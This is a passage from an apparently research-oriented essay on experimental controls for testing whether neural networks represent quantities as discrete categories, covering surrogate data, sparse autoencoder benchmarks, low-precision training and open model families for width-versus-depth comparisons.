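The experimenter can use smooth surrogate data to check whether the measuring method creates the categories. They compute the average of the real activations and their covariance, which describes how much each neuron varies and how neurons vary together. They then draw artificial activations from a Gaussian distribution with the same average and covariance. These have no clusters, so if k-means, an SAE or a histogram finds equally clear categories in them, the categories found in the real activations don't count as evidence. In a second test, the experimenter trains new networks on temperatures drawn from a Gaussian distribution with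 the same average and variance as the original clustered ones. If the categories disappear, the clusters in the data were necessary for them to form.

SAEs need to be tested on data whose true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides large sets of artificial activations whose known features overlap, occur together and form hierarchies. One type of SAE reconstructed these activations better by exploiting interference between features, without learning the features themselves. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the benchmark's standard version has 16,384 features and two main scores. One measures how well the SAE's directions match the true ones, and the other measures whether its entries are active on the right inputs. Both scores ignore how strongly a feature is active, so neither shows whether the feature is simply on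 or off or varies in strength.

Curves need a separate test, and Bhalla and colleagues built one from mixtures of known curved shapes in 128 dimensions. Their SAEs were best at describing each shape with a small, fixed group of entries when about four entries were active per input. The same circle can therefore look more or less divided depending on how many entries the SAE allows to be active. For the compass directions, the experimenter should try several values of this setting and trust only the categories that appear at all of them.

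The comparisons also have to separate the effect of a network's size from the effect of how well it has learned. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) reports losses for language models of different shapes, all with about 20 million parameters. A model with one layer 1,276 neurons wide had a loss of 1.29, while one with 20 layers, each 296 neurons wide, had a loss of 1.06. If the deeper model had sharper categories, the cause could be its depth, its narrower layers or its better predictions.

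The experimenter should compare the networks twice, once at equal size after equal training and once at equal loss. The second comparison can use an earlier saved version of the better network, although that version will have had less training. If sharper borders appear in both comparisons, neither better predictions nor longer training is likely to explain them. Where noise sets a floor on the loss and makes equal loss impossible, the experimenter can instead compare networks whose losses are equally far above the floor. Abdullah X did something similar by stopping training once each network's loss was within 0.02 nats of the best possible.

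Depth by itself may also affect the results of the transfer test. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives laws for how depth changes the development of abstract representations and shows that abstraction in a deep image network changes in complicated ways during training. A single measurement at the end of training could miss these changes, so the experimenter should run the transfer test on every saved version of the network.

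### Low precision as a limit

Storing numbers with fewer bits limits a network, but it can also impose the discreteness that the experiment is meant to test for. If the experimenter rounds the narrow neuron's output to 2 bits, it will have at most four values, whatever the network would have learned otherwise. Adding noise is better here because it limits the information the output carries but still lets it vary continuously. Rounding is more useful in wide layers, where even a few bits per neuron allow far more combinations than the network needs.

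Researchers round weights more often than activations. Rounding weights limits the description length of the network, not the information in a layer. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) restricted most weights to −1, 0 or 1 but kept the activations at 16 bits. They trained language models with 2.5 to 50 million parameters on invented biographies. Because they knew how much information the biographies contained, they could calculate how many bits each model had learned.

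The results are weaker evidence that limited precision destroys detail than they first appear, because the loss also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. With a standard training schedule, the smallest three-valued models stored 36 per cent as much as full-precision models, and the largest stored only 6 per cent. But the three-valued models had learned much more earlier in training and then lost it. Those with 25 million parameters did so when they spent too long at a learning rate of about 0.0001 to 0.0002. Keeping the rate high and lowering it only near the end let them store 2.7 times as much at the same precision, and let the largest models store 4.3 times as much.

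In the collapsed models that Paudel and Sheshappanavar examined closely, the whole increase in error came from a single detail, the month of birth, which even the full-precision models had never learned to predict. Their predictions of the other details were almost unchanged. One of the three largest full-precision models had a similar collapse. An experimenter who compared only the final models could easily have concluded that low precision makes networks discard detail, although the training schedule caused much of the difference.

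Low precision is therefore a reasonable way to vary description length, as long as the experimenter tries several schedules and measures the networks throughout training. The final loss alone isn't enough, because in the models with up to 25 million parameters, three-valued weights raised perplexity (a common measure of prediction error) by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.6, even where the measured knowledge had fallen by more than 90 per cent.

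### Carrying the test to open models

Researchers can make some of these comparisons with language models that anyone can download. *Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) probably provides the best set for separating width from depth. It has 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, 11 widths from 256 to 3,072 and 18 depths from 3 to 80 layers. The larger sizes each include an ordinary, a wide and a deep model with about the same number of parameters. McLeish and colleagues saved each model after every 2 billion tokens of training, so a researcher can compare models at equal size, equal training or equal loss. They also trained versions with half the learning rate and versions with a final period of falling rates, so a researcher can also test whether the schedule affects the categories.

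Other sets of models cover the remaining factors. *Pythia* (2023) trained models of every size on the same data in the same order, and *PolyPythias* (2025) adds runs for a total of ten random seeds at each of five sizes. A difference between two sizes means little unless it is larger than the usual difference between seeds. *Spectra* (2024) includes models with three-valued weights and ordinary models of the same sizes, trained on identical data. A larger three-valued model might match the loss of a smaller ordinary one, which would allow a comparison at equal loss.

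A researcher could use ages as an example of an interval, weekdays or months as a circle, and animal species as clusters, then repeat the same measurements on each model. Janiak and colleagues' steepness measure would be easy to run on all 22 models because it needs only pairs of prompts. The model families they used can't separate the causes. OLMo-7B, for example, has more layers than OLMo-1B, but its layers are also twice as wide, and it has separate tables of numbers for reading and predicting words, while OLMo-1B uses one table for both.

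Even with better families, a researcher can't hold everything fixed. All these models predict tokens, so there is no continuous target to compare with the categorical one. The hidden quantities are unevenly spread because people write about 20 °C more often than 19.3 °C and use round numbers for ages. Nobody has set the noise in these models' layers, and the usable range of an activation is unknown, so we can't use the theory to predict the number of levels.

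Limiting a model's activations only after training can't show how the limit would have shaped its representations, because the model learned without it. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) rounds the activations of open models and compares three versions of each activation: the rounded one, the same one with chosen SAE features set to zero, and one with those features restored to their full-precision strengths. If restoring the features for temperature improved the model's predictions and restoring those for species didn't, that would suggest the model uses temperature as a scale, but not whether a limit during training would have changed this.

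A stronger test would train several copies of a saved *Gemstones* model further, adding a different amount of noise to each copy in one layer where every neuron has a fixed range. The copies would start from identical weights and see identical data. If the noise creates categories, copies with more noise should develop fewer and more widely separated levels, for both ages and species. Tokens would be discrete in every copy, so they couldn't explain a difference between copies. However, the noise might have its effect only because the model has to choose between words.
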